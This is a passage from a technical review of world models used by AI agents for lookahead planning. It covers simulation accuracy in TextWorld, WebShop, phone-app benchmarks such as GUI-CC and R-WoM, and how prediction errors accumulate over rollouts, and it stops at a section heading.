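The world model's predictions of whether a run succeeded were less reliable than its descriptions. In TextWorld, it predicted success in every run by GPT-4o-mini, but only 69% of those runs succeeded on replay. In SciWorld, it sometimes underestimated success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46% of tasks according to the world model and 58% on replay. A planner that relies on a predicted "task complete" would make both kinds of error.

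One-step accuracy was also not a reliable guide to the better simulator for WebShop. The Llama model had fewer exact matches than the Qwen model, 77% against 79%, but a higher average consistency ratio, 0.76 against 0.67. For GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.56 with the Qwen model and 0.77 with the Llama model. These differences come from a few dozen successful runs at most, so they may not be stable, but they don't support choosing a world model by its one-step score.

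The group also ran tests in unfamiliar ALFWorld surroundings. The Qwen model's average ratio was 0.94 in familiar rooms with a new layout and 0.96 in new kinds of rooms, so it does not seem to have memorised particular houses, although it again had the list of what each one contained.

### Agents that behave differently from the training data

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest ratio in every environment except ALFWorld. Li and colleagues attribute this to the world model's training data, which came from GPT-4o. A weaker agent takes more actions that are irrelevant to the task, and the data contains few examples of what those actions lead to. In their later survey of text world models, they describe the same drift in simulators used to train agents and consider it unsolved for models that write free text.

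The 2025 paper also states that strong agents such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude reliably exceed a ratio of 0.90. Its results support this in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but the three agents range from 0.58 to 0.82 in WebShop, and GPT-5 and Claude are just below 0.90 in SciWorld. The WebShop results suggest that a capable agent cannot make up for a world model that lacks information about the shop's products.

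If unfamiliar behaviour is the problem, training on the runs of several agents should help. To test this, the group trained two world models for SciWorld on 4,000 runs each. One model's runs all came from GPT-4o, while the other's included 1,000 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They tested both models with those four agents and with four others.

For GPT-4o-mini, which contributed no training data, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average for the four agents that contributed no data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and the group concludes that diverse behaviour in the training data is crucial. But replay success across those four agents rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. GPT-4o-mini succeeds so rarely that its improvement amounts to about eight tasks in 200, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The ratio also fell for Claude, which did contribute data, from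 0.87 to 0.75. Mixed data may help with weak or erratic agents, but this experiment does not show a general gain.

For lookahead the question matters even with a competent agent, which still has to simulate some bad candidate actions.

### Starting from real search results

In WebShop, most of the drift comes from the search results. Li and colleagues therefore tried anchoring, which uses real observations to keep a simulation from drifting. They started each rollout with the results of a real search and let the world model simulate the rest. With GPT-4o as the agent, the consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

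After the search, the agent opens a product, selects a size and a colour, and clicks Buy. These steps follow the same pattern for every product, and much of what the model needs to predict them is already on the page. The real search supplies the results, the one part the model would otherwise have to invent. A search is quick and changes nothing in the shop, so an agent could safely run it even on a live site.

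The result is striking, but the group reports it in one sentence, for one agent, and without the success rates. The task's unpredictable content also appears mostly at the start. When an agent books a flight, by contrast, seat availability and the final price may appear only after several pages, and real search results would not include them.

### Remembering earlier steps in phone apps

A world model has more to keep track of in a graphical interface than in a text game. In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone world models preserve what earlier steps established, such as which app is open, what text the agent has typed or which item it has saved. They call this contextual consistency. A sequence of screens is consistent if some real sequence of hidden states could have produced all of them.

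The benchmark has two parts, and in both the world model builds each screen on its own previous predictions. The offline part uses 500 recordings of people's phone tasks. The world model receives the first real screen and then the recorded actions, one at a time. The main score is the share of those actions that the predicted screens support without a break from the start:

progress = L / T

where T is the number of recorded actions and L is the number that remain possible before the first failure. If a task has 12 actions and the third requires a button that the predicted screen lacks, progress is 2/12, or 17%.

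The online part replaces the recording with an agent, GPT-5.5, which chooses actions based on the predicted screens. This part has 200 tasks in 30 apps. People carried out each task in an Android emulator and wrote down milestones, and the score is the share of those milestones that the agent reaches in order. The agent is allowed about twice as many steps as a person needed.

GPT-5.5 also serves as the judge of whether the context persists and whether each screen is usable. All scores are out of 100, and "with history" means that the model also sees up to three earlier screens and actions:

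| World model | Usable screens, offline | Context kept, offline | Progress, offline | Context kept, online | Milestones, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5, with history | 99.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 93.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.6 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 57.5 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with history | 99.6 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 83.3 | 48.1 |
| Code2World | 95.8 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
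| Code2World, with history | 96.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 54.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 68.3 | 43.9 |
| Flux.2-dev | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the predicted screens are readable and look usable, but that is almost no evidence that they are correct. Flux.2-dev, a general image model without interface training, drew screens that looked usable 94% of the time, but they supported none of the recorded actions. Overall image similarity was hardly more informative. On one measure, Flux.2-dev scored 69.9 and Claude with history scored 73.4. When the judge compared individual elements with the real screen, no model scored above 18.

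Even the best models make very little progress offline, partly because of how the test works. A predicted page of search results can be plausible but lack the item the person tapped, and the count stops there. Online, the agent can choose something else. GPT-5.5's scores of 15 offline and 71 online therefore don't mean that it understands the online apps five times as well.

Fu and colleagues conclude that history makes the screens more consistent without a matching gain in task progress. This is true offline, where history raises Code2World's context score by 16 points and its progress score by less than one. But online, history raised milestone progress from 51.2 to 70.9 for GPT-5.5 and from 19.4 to 32.2 for Code2World, so a few remembered screens can help considerably when the agent can adapt.

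GPT-5.5's lead as a simulator in the online part is less certain because GPT-5.5 is also the agent and the judge. Offline, where no agent takes part, Claude does slightly better. The judge also missed errors in many of the high-scoring rollouts that Fu and colleagues inspected, including wrong items, outdated search queries and saved settings that had disappeared.

They also labelled 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by hand. In about 42%, the errors came from missing knowledge of the app or of Android, such as what appears after tapping an icon. In about 33%, a small early error grew as the model took its own predicted screens as input. In about 25%, the model failed to preserve details from earlier screens. For example, a home screen might reappear with its icons rearranged and the needed app missing.

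GUI-CC gives a second reason not to choose a world model by its one-step score. On Code2World's own benchmark, Xu and colleagues' code model scored about ten points higher than Code2World. In GUI-CC's online part, with history, the agent reached 32.2% of milestones on screens generated by Code2World and 19.9% on screens generated by Xu and colleagues' model. Without history, Xu and colleagues' model led narrowly, by 22.6% to 19.4%.

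### Drawing ten screens in a row

In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how image quality changes over longer rollouts. Their model, Infinite-Dreamer, edits one phone screenshot into the next. They built it to produce training data for agents, and the larger version takes 57 seconds per image, which would be too slow for most lookahead.

Infinite-Dreamer receives the current screenshot and a written description of what to add and remove. In the one-step test, another model writes this description after seeing the real next screen. The scores therefore measure how well Infinite-Dreamer draws a known change, not how well it predicts what will change. A version trained to work from the action alone scored 22 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 68 for the version that received the description.

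A language model rated the screens for accuracy, completeness, fit with the context and preservation of the unchanged parts. The average scores were:

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Dreamer, 9 billion parameters | 70.71 | 64.21 | 48.84 |
| The same model before training | 64.00 | 42.53 | 29.61 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 | 65.55 | 47.46 | 40.96 |

The first row loses about six points between one step and five, and another fifteen between five and ten. Training on interface screenshots added only seven points at one step but about 20 at five and ten, so a one-step test would have greatly understated its value. The exact rate of decline is uncertain because two of the weaker image editors, and the smaller model before training, scored higher at ten steps than at five. Quality is unlikely to recover in a real rollout, so the ratings must be noisy or the samples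 differ in difficulty.

Ning and colleagues also ran a usability check on 1,599 imagined tasks. For each screen, a language model tried to carry out the planned next action and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A screen passed if the rating was at least 90. Step validity is the share of screens that pass at a given step, and survival is the share of tasks reaching that step whose screens have all passed so far:

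| Step | Step validity | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 39.8% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 30.4% |
| 7 | 80.4% | 24.1% |
| 8 | 79.4% | 18.7% |
| 9 | 81.2% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 9.3% |

Only 302 of the tasks lasted ten steps, and about 28 of those (9.3%) passed at every step. Most of the fall in survival is what one would expect if each screen's chance of failing were independent of earlier screens, although Ning and colleagues attribute the fall to compounding degradation. Multiplying the first five validity rates gives 39.8%, which matches the observed figure, and multiplying all ten gives 12.9%, not far above the observed 9.3%.

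This is consistent with the falling quality scores, because the usability check has no real screen to compare with. A screen can drift from the actual app and still pass if it contains the button needed for the next step. A language model also plans every step of an imagined task in advance, so a faulty screen cannot send the agent down a different path, which could happen in GUI-CC's online part.

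### How far the results carry over to live websites

The text games are small, closed worlds with a limited number of rooms and objects, a fixed set of commands and replies built from templates. Nothing changes unless the player acts. ALFWorld's results show that a small fine-tuned model can keep track of such a world for a whole task when it knows the starting state. Parts of ordinary software are similar, such as a settings menu whose switches are all visible. For a shopping site, the equivalent of the starting state would be its database and the code that reads it, which an outside agent doesn't have.

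WebShop is closer to the real web because its search results depend on a catalogue that the world model cannot see. But it is a single shop with a simple text layout and a stable catalogue, and the world model was trained on 70,000 runs there. An agent on the open web visits sites its world model has no recordings of, so 77–79% exact match and a ratio of 0.67 are probably optimistic for an unfamiliar shop, especially a live one whose stock and prices change.

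GUI-CC's failures are a better guide to live interfaces than failures in the games. GUI-CC uses real apps, and its tasks include returning to an item after switching apps, which websites also require. Its scores come from phones and mostly from a language-model judge, so they are more useful for predicting what kinds of mistakes a browser agent would meet than how often it would meet them. Infinite-Dreamer's numbers apply least to a lookahead agent, because such an agent has no description of the next page to work from.

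Most lookahead agents are also less exposed to drift than these long rollouts suggest, because they replan from the real page after every action. At a horizon of 1, the model never predicts from its own output. But even the first prediction may be mostly invented when an action's result depends on hidden content, as with a search. An agent can run the search on the real site and simulate only steps it cannot undo, such as clicking Buy. In a separate WebShop experiment, Li and colleagues used their world model to check a purchase before the agent made it.

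## Where prediction errors enter and how they accumulate

An agent that simulates a search instead of running it must also imagine everything that comes after. Suppose a person wants waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for less than 90 dollars, and asks the agent to put them in the cart. The cart already holds a pair of socks for 12 dollars. With a horizon of 3, one rollout might look like this:

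1. The agent searches for "waterproof black and blue sneakers". The world model predicts a results page with a pair called TrailLite at the top, for 79 dollars.
2. The agent clicks on TrailLite. The world model predicts a product page that mentions a waterproof upper and a soft sole.
3. The agent clicks "Add to Cart". The world model predicts a cart that contains TrailLite, with a total of 79 dollars.

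The evaluator classifies the shoes as meeting every condition and scores the rollout 1.0, but each step could be wrong for a different reason.

### Five errors in one rollout

The shop keeps its catalogue on a server, so the world model had to make up the search results. Servers also hold stock levels and permissions. For example, a code-hosting site may show a "Merge" button to a user who isn't allowed to merge, and reject the merge only after the click. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists look-alike states among the recurring failures of world models, because an agent that can't tell two screens apart may take a wrong action it can't undo.

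A world model has to predict when actions will fail as well as when they will succeed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents language models trained to simulate environments for agents, includes tests in which the correct prediction is an error, such as when an agent tries to delete a file that doesn't exist or write to a read-only path. Training improved the models' performance on these tests. But these errors are deterministic, and a model can often infer them from earlier commands. Failures on a shopping site can be harder to predict, because a results page doesn't show that a shoe sold out a minute ago.

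The product page in step 2 contains invented details. Even if the shop sells TrailLite for 79 dollars, the results page doesn't describe the sole. The world model filled in that description, and the search terms made a favourable one likely. Some world models, including R-WoM's, also receive the person's request, which gives them more to copy from. Xiao and colleagues found that WebWorld's predictions lean towards the agent's intended outcome.

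In step 3, the model imagines clicking "Add to Cart", although the product page it predicted includes no such button. On the real page, the button might stay inactive until the shopper picks a size. Gu and colleagues saw this kind of failure in WebDreamer's longer rollouts, where the model tended to imagine whatever action would complete the task, even when nothing on the predicted page allowed it.

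The predicted cart is also missing the socks, so its total is $79 instead of $91. The agent had information about the socks before the search, but they didn't appear on either of the pages in between. The hand-labelled failures in GUI-CC showed that phone world models make the same mistake.

Finally, the evaluator accepted the rollout. WebDreamer instructs the evaluator to treat an unreasonable prediction as a probable failure, but nothing here is unreasonable. The predicted steps are consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that they match how the real site would behave.

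*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, the household text game. An agent tries to put down a tissue box, and the attempt fails in the real game, but a prompted world model predicts that it works. The agent continues as if it no longer holds the box, and the world model reports that the task is complete, although the same actions don't complete it in the real game. The paper's own simulator, Trace2Env, keeps a separate record of where each object is, so the box stays in the agent's hands after the failed attempt and the agent recovers.

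Agents make similar mistakes in real environments. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that misread the result of an early command and keep reasoning as if it had succeeded. But an agent in a real environment keeps receiving evidence of the failure, which it would not get in a rollout because the world model builds the later pages on the mistake.

### WebDreamer with longer horizons

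In the first version of their paper, Gu and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 2 and 3 on 100 shopping tasks from VisualWebArena. GPT-4o predicted a description of the changes, the page's HTML or its accessibility tree. All three formats beat the reactive agent at short horizons, but their performance dropped at a horizon of 3. The drop was largest for descriptions of changes, which fell below the reactive agent.

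A description of changes doesn't list what the agent could click next, so the model has to work that out from the original screenshot and its own earlier predictions. This format worked as well as the others for one or two steps.

A later version of the paper repeats the test on live websites from Online-Mind2Web. Lookahead beat the reactive agent at all three horizons, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew because the rollouts from different actions became more alike.

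In the disk example, the model simulates a click after "Electronics" that leads to a page of disks. After "Office Products", it may well simulate a different click that also leads to a page of disks, because in both cases it generates actions meant to complete the task. The evaluator then has to compare two successful endings, although the agent needs a comparison of the first clicks.

Some of this similarity is real. Several routes through a shop can lead to the same product, and the agent loses only a little time by taking a longer one. The similarity becomes a problem when one of the routes doesn't exist and the imagined actions hide this. *Agentic World Modeling* makes the related point that, for planning, a rough model whose predictions depend on the action is more useful than a detailed one whose predictions barely do.

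### How errors add up

If each prediction is correct with probability p, the errors are independent, and a wrong page can never lead back to a right one, then a rollout of H steps is correct with probability

p^H

With p = 0.9, this is 0.73 for three steps, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

The formula for independent errors fits some data well. In Gu and colleagues' ranking test, it estimates the share of tasks without a mistake from the accuracy at each decision point, and is within three percentage points for all five world models. However, every prediction started from a real page, so one mistake could not cause the next. Ning and colleagues' imagined phone screens also failed at close to the rate expected for independent errors, but a planner had fixed their steps in advance.

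In a web rollout, one mistake often causes the next. If the product TrailLite doesn't exist, the chance that its predicted page is correct is zero, not 0.9.

Errors also cluster by website. Suppose a world model predicts every step correctly on the half of sites that are familiar to it, and 80% of steps correctly on the unfamiliar half. Its average accuracy is 90% per step, so the simple formula gives 0.9⁵ = 59% correct five-step rollouts, while the actual share is (1 + 0.8⁵)/2 = 66%. The formula underestimates the overall share but greatly overestimates the share on unfamiliar sites, where only 33% of rollouts are correct.

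The model can also recover from errors, contrary to the assumption that they are permanent. If it predicts a product page badly, clicking the shop's logo still leads to the home page, which it may predict correctly. If half of all wrong pages lead back to a right one, the fifth page is correct 84% of the time. Many errors are also harmless from the start, which is one reason agents in WebShop succeeded on replay much more often than their one-step accuracy would suggest.

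A different calculation treats errors as distances instead of as right or wrong. Let dₖ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps. Each step can add a new error of at most e, and it can multiply the existing distance by at most L, the sensitivity:

dₖ₊₁ ≤ L·dₖ + e

The rollout starts from the real page, so d₀ = 0. After one step the distance is at most e, after two at most e + Le, and after H steps

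d_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

Suppose the distance is the number of wrong elements, and each step multiplies the existing errors by at most L and adds at most two new ones. After five steps, the predicted state has at most about 4 wrong elements if L = 0.5, 10 if L = 1, and 62 if L = 2. So whether a long rollout is usable depends more on how the errors spread than on how many the model makes at each step.

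*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for states that consist of linked nodes, such as tools that depend on one another. Its L combines one factor for the links with another for the model's weights. Song and Cai tested the bound on seven types of artificial graph with 50 nodes each. The estimated amplification ranged from 8.7 to 224.9 per step, so the bound, which covers the worst case, allowed enormous errors after 32 steps. But the median squared error was never above 0.0005, and it was smallest on the graph with the highest amplification, so a bound like this gives little idea of the typical error. However, rollouts did diverge in five of the 21 combinations of graph and random seed.

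A suitable L is hard to find for web pages. If a shop has one pair of shoes left instead of none, the two states differ by a single number, but "Buy now" leads to a confirmation page in one case and an error page in the other. An expired login has the same effect. An L large enough to cover such jumps would be too large to be informative. The limit e is also hard to set, because a world model that is accurate on most pages can be completely wrong about the results of a search.

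Errors may appear suddenly instead of growing steadily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points to a similar pattern in agents that run a simulated vending-machine business over long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These agents acted in the environment itself rather than in a model's predictions of it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

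The size of the error also limits how much value the agent can lose by choosing the wrong action. Suppose the predicted value of each action is within δ of its true value. In the worst case, the agent picks an action overrated by δ and passes over a better one underrated by δ, so it loses at most 2δ. Song and Cai's bound on planning losses contains the same factor of two. If the true value of the best action exceeds that of every other action by more than 2δ, the agent still picks it.

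### Writing the whole rollout at once

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feeding predictions back into the model itself causes errors. It compares a model that predicts one step at a time with one that receives the whole action sequence and predicts every effect in a single output. Both used the same base model, data and training method, and the second was more accurate over long horizons.

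A false fact planted in the starting state persisted from step to step when the model took its own predictions as input, but its effect faded when the model wrote everything in one output.

Their model lists only what each action changes, and an ordinary program applies these edits to the current state. In the shopping example, the edit for step 3 would add TrailLite to the cart, and the program would copy the socks and everything else that had not changed. The model can still leave out a fact when it first describes the state, but it can't drop one later by rewriting the whole state.

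The evaluation covered three text environments. At a horizon of 10, the method scored 12.3% higher than the best model working from the raw history in ScienceWorld, a laboratory game, and 9.3% higher in CEO-Bench. In Jericho, error fell by nearly 30%. The method was also the only one compared whose predictions responded reliably to changes in the planned actions, which matters when rollouts look alike.

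None of these environments is a live website. The method also requires all the actions in advance, whereas a lookahead agent usually chooses its second imagined action after reading the first predicted page. R-WoM avoids this requirement by generating the actions and predicted states together in one response.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Choosing the highest of several scores introduces an error of its own. Suppose three candidates are equally good, and each score is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The highest score usually has a positive error, so the agent usually overestimates the candidate it picks.

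The average size of that error follows from a simple fact about any three numbers a, b and c:

highest − lowest = (|a − b| + |b − c| + |a − c|) / 2

For normally distributed errors, each of the three differences averages 2σ/√π, so the gap between highest and lowest averages 3σ/√π. The highest score lies half of that above the true value, on average:

3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.16σ with five candidates and 1.87σ with twenty. In the earlier WebDreamer example, averaging five judgements left a standard error of about 0.11, so the top-scoring of three equally good candidates would score about 0.09 too high on average.

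More judgements help only up to a point because they all concern the same prediction. If errors in the predicted pages add a standard deviation of 0.2 to the scores, the total standard deviation with five judgements is √(0.2² + 0.11²) = 0.23. Using twenty judgements lowers it only to 0.21. To reduce the part due to prediction errors, the agent would need several independent predictions of each outcome.

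If the candidates are equally good, an inflated score does no harm unless the agent compares it with a fixed minimum, for example before placing an order. Inflated scores also matter when some outcomes are harder to predict than others, because they bias the agent toward actions whose outcomes its world model predicts poorly. Suppose opening the product description is worth 0.6 and always gets the right score, while an unfamiliar "Express order" button is worth 0.5 and its score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent picks the button 31% of the time, and each time it does, the button's score is at least 0.1 too high.

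*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the same problem in planning more generally, saying that a planner that searches for high predicted value will exploit the model's errors. Longer rollouts worsen the problem because they add more error to each score. ATLAS counters this by lowering the value of rollouts that contain uncertain transitions.

More candidates should strengthen the effect, but they also raise the chance that one of them is a good action. Mei and colleagues tried two, three and five candidates with R-WoM on desktop tasks. Going from two to three raised success for all three agents by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Going from three to five lowered success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet and raised it for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but each change was about one task or less.

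### R-WoM: simulating with the manual open

R-WoM gives the world model written instructions for the software it simulates. Mei and colleagues built R-WoM after testing how well Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could predict near and distant outcomes without help.

In the test of near outcomes, a model was given a page and an action and had to choose which of two pages would come next. The wrong option was the page from the same run whose wording was most similar to the correct one. On 100 examples from WebArena, the three models chose correctly 77%, 81% and 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chae and colleagues had found an average of 55% in a similar test with earlier models.

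In the test of distant outcomes, each model wrote complete plans from the first screen. A judge checked each plan against a tutorial for the software and rejected it if any step covered by the tutorial had the wrong label, location or method. The three models' pass rates, over 40 plans each, were 50%, 55% and 65%. The rates rose to 90%, 85% and 95% when the models could read retrieved tutorials while planning.

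These two tests don't establish Mei and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy deteriorates sharply over long horizons. Guessing gives 50% in the first and close to zero in the second. A five-step plan with a constant 92% chance of success at each step would also pass only 66% of the time. Tutorials improved the results partly because the correct answers came from them too, so a plan that reached the goal by another route could fail. The second test does show that these models often lack specific knowledge of the software and can use that knowledge when they get it.

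#### How it works

The tutorials come from WikiHow and from official documentation for programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GitLab. Mei and colleagues split them into more than 30,000 passages. At the start of a task, a language model rewrites the request as a clearer question, so that "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about forking the ChatGPT repository in GitLab. The system retrieves passages similar in meaning to this question. The language model then ranks them by relevance, and the top five go into the prompt.

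At each step, the proposer suggests actions, and the world model receives the tutorials and writes a rollout for each action. It is instructed to follow a tutorial where it matches the current screen and to rely on its own knowledge otherwise. The evaluator also receives the tutorials when it ranks the rollouts.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to insert a screenshot from the desktop at the cursor's position in a document. Without tutorials, the agent loses the cursor's position and gets stuck. With them, it uses the Insert Image command and the cursor stays where it is.

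#### Results

The main experiments used only tasks for which Mei and colleagues had found a tutorial. There were 113 from WebArena and either 85 or 87 from OSWorld, since the paper gives both numbers. Success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Benchmark and agent | Reactive | Reactive with tutorials | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
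| OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

The abstract reports relative improvements over the next best method of up to 23.4% on OSWorld (7.3 percentage points, or about six tasks) and 16.3% on WebArena (4.0 percentage points, or about five tasks).

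On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from tutorials alone and 2.8 points from lookahead alone, but 10 points from R-WoM. This suggests that the tutorials were most useful for predicting outcomes. However, R-WoM also differs from WebDreamer in that it writes each rollout in one response and ranks the candidates together. Replacing the ranking with separate scores lowered success on OSWorld by 2.4 to 2.9 points. No experiment removed only the tutorials, so their exact contribution is unknown.

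Irrelevant tutorials seem to have done little harm to R-WoM. It had the same outcome as WebDreamer on each of the 4 or 5 OSWorld tasks and 16 or 17 WebArena tasks where retrieval failed.

Mei and colleagues also varied the horizon from one to four steps. WebDreamer's success rate rose at first, levelled off quickly and declined beyond two steps. R-WoM did better throughout and improved up to about three steps before it declined. Knowledge of the software thus made roughly one more step of simulation useful. However, these results measure task success, which could also decline because rollouts look alike or scores become noisier, even if each prediction stays equally accurate.

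#### Stronger agents

Mei and colleagues later added Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also tested R-WoM on OSWorld tasks that have no official tutorial. For these tasks, a language model wrote about 1,300 tutorials from 2,000 recordings of other tasks.

| OSWorld tasks and agent | Reactive | Reactive with tutorials | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official tutorials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.4% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 39.1% |
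| Official tutorials, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.2% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 56.7% |
| Official tutorials, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.1% | 60.4% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| Written from recordings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.3% | 33.4% | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| Written from recordings, Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.8% | 36.9% | 34.4% | 39.3% |
| Written from recordings, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 49.3% |

Lookahead without tutorials helped none of these agents much. On the tasks that have official tutorials, it raised scores by 1.4 to 3.0 points, or one to three tasks. On the other tasks, it lowered the scores of the two older agents by 1.4 points each and raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by half a point.

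R-WoM's advantage over the reactive agent did not shrink much as the agents improved. It was 9.7, 8.5 and 8.7 points with official tutorials, and exactly 3.46 points for all three agents with tutorials from recordings. Identical gains would be a surprising coincidence in three separate experiments. The official-tutorial results are a best case, because Mei and colleagues selected those tasks for having explicit instructions.

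### Which remedies address which errors

The simplest remedy is to keep the horizon short and replan from the real page after each action. *Agentic World Modeling* recommends dividing a long task into short parts with results the agent can check, and replanning often, rather than making one-step predictions look better. But an agent with a short horizon misses delayed consequences. Koh and colleagues' search on real pages was still improving at a depth of five actions, so accurate long rollouts would be useful. A short horizon also doesn't address errors caused by hidden server state.

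Anchoring deals with hidden state by replacing an invented page with a real one, as *From Word to World* did with WebShop's search results. In the sneaker example, a real search would show whether TrailLite exists, and opening the product page would answer the question about the sole. The agent could also open the cart and find the socks. Anchoring cannot help with "Place order", because the agent can see the real result only by placing the order.

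Retrieval supplies knowledge that stays the same between visits. A help page may explain that the shopper has to choose a size before adding shoes to the cart, which would prevent the impossible click in step 3, but it can't show how many pairs are left. Anchoring complements retrieval by supplying what the software currently contains. Retrieval also depends on the quality of the documentation, as the smaller gains with tutorials made from recordings suggest.

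Simulating only when the agent is unsure gives bad predictions fewer chances to overturn good actions. In R-WoM, this cut the use of the world model by 80–84%. With official tutorials, the success rate fell only slightly, from 39.1% to 37.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 67.8% to 66.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the selective version of R-WoM read 32 million tokens over the whole test, compared with 69 million for the full version, 205 million for WebDreamer and 29 million for the reactive agent. Xu and colleagues' phone agents did better with text predictions when they reconsidered only uncertain actions.

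This remedy depends on the agent noticing that it is in trouble. R-WoM instructs the agent to propose more than one candidate action only when it is stuck or its previous actions have failed. If nothing has failed and the agent is confident about ordering the white sneakers, it proposes a single action and buys them without any simulation.

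## Whether the predictions improve the choice of action

Simulating only when the agent is unsure saves computation, but it doesn't show how much the predictions help when the agent uses them. A more accurate world model doesn't always lead to better choices, because the agent only needs to know which candidate action is best.

### Errors that change the choice and errors that don't

On the sneaker page from the earlier examples, the colour is still set to white, and the agent can either select black and blue or click Buy. Suppose that with perfect predictions the evaluator would score the colour change 0.7 and the purchase 0.5, because the white pair meets most of the shopper's conditions.

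If the world model wrongly predicts a price of 95 dollars instead of 80 on both pages, the evaluator might lower each score by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.3. The agent still selects the colour, so the error does no harm even though the price is important.

Now suppose the price is correct and the only mistake is in the prediction for Buy, where the predicted confirmation page shows the black-and-blue pair instead of the white pair. The predicted page differs from the real one by only a few words, but the evaluator raises the action's score from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent orders the white shoes.

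If the true values of the two actions are v₁ and v₂ and the errors in their scores are e₁ and e₂, the agent picks the first action when

(v₁ − v₂) + (e₁ − e₂) > 0

Only the difference between the errors matters. If each error has a standard deviation of σ and the two have a correlation of ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

One world model may have large errors that mostly affect both candidate actions alike (σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.9), while another has errors half as large but uncorrelated between the candidates (σ = 0.15, ρ = 0). The error in the predicted difference between the candidates has a standard deviation of 0.13 for the first model and 0.21 for the second. If the true gap is 0.2 and the errors are normally distributed, the agent picks the wrong action about 7% of the time with the first model and about 17% with the second.

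Fidelity measures miss this because they score each predicted page by itself. A world model that copies the current page can score well when little changes, but it gives the evaluator the same page for every candidate action. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026), which uses a world model to check agents' actions, includes a test that comes closer to measuring what lookahead requires. The test replaces the recorded action with a different one and counts how often the prediction for the recorded action is closer to the real next screen than the prediction for the replacement. A model that ignored the action would do no better than chance.

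### WebDreamer without its simulations

Gu and colleagues tested whether WebDreamer beats a reactive agent simply by reconsidering its options. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, they removed the simulation and had the evaluator score each candidate action directly. Success rose slightly above the reactive agent's but stayed well below the full method's, and they concluded that simulation plays a crucial role.

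This comparison is fairer than many in earlier sections, because the agent could choose among several candidate actions both with and without predictions. But the effect is small in absolute terms. In the paper's main results for the shopping site, the full method raises success from 19.3% to 26.3%, so the difference between simulating and only reranking is at most seven or eight tasks.

The evaluator was also a prompted GPT-4o, with no training in judging actions. If GPT-4o writes the predictions as well, they can't contain any knowledge that the evaluator lacks. They probably help by making the model write out what a click would do before judging it. An evaluator trained on examples to recognize correct actions might not need that step.

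### What decision value measures

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, tested such an evaluator. Their paper, from Amazon Web Services and George Washington University, is dated September 2026. It defines the decision value of a world model as the improvement in action selection that its predictions add beyond an equally trained evaluator that does not see them:

DV = M(evaluator with predictions) − M(evaluator without predictions)

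M can be any measure of how well the agent chooses. Both evaluators must have the same candidates, training labels, base model and training method, and differ only in whether they receive the predicted screens. The result applies only to that pairing of world model and evaluator, because the same predictions may add a lot to a weak evaluator and nothing to a strong one.

A prediction helps an agent choose an action when it reveals a consequence that changes the choice, and even a vague prediction can do this. If the goal is to save a document and the dialog has a Save button, a competent evaluator learns nothing new from a perfect prediction of the dialog closing. A vague prediction could change the choice if it showed that a file with the same name already exists.

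### Fixed predictions and different judges

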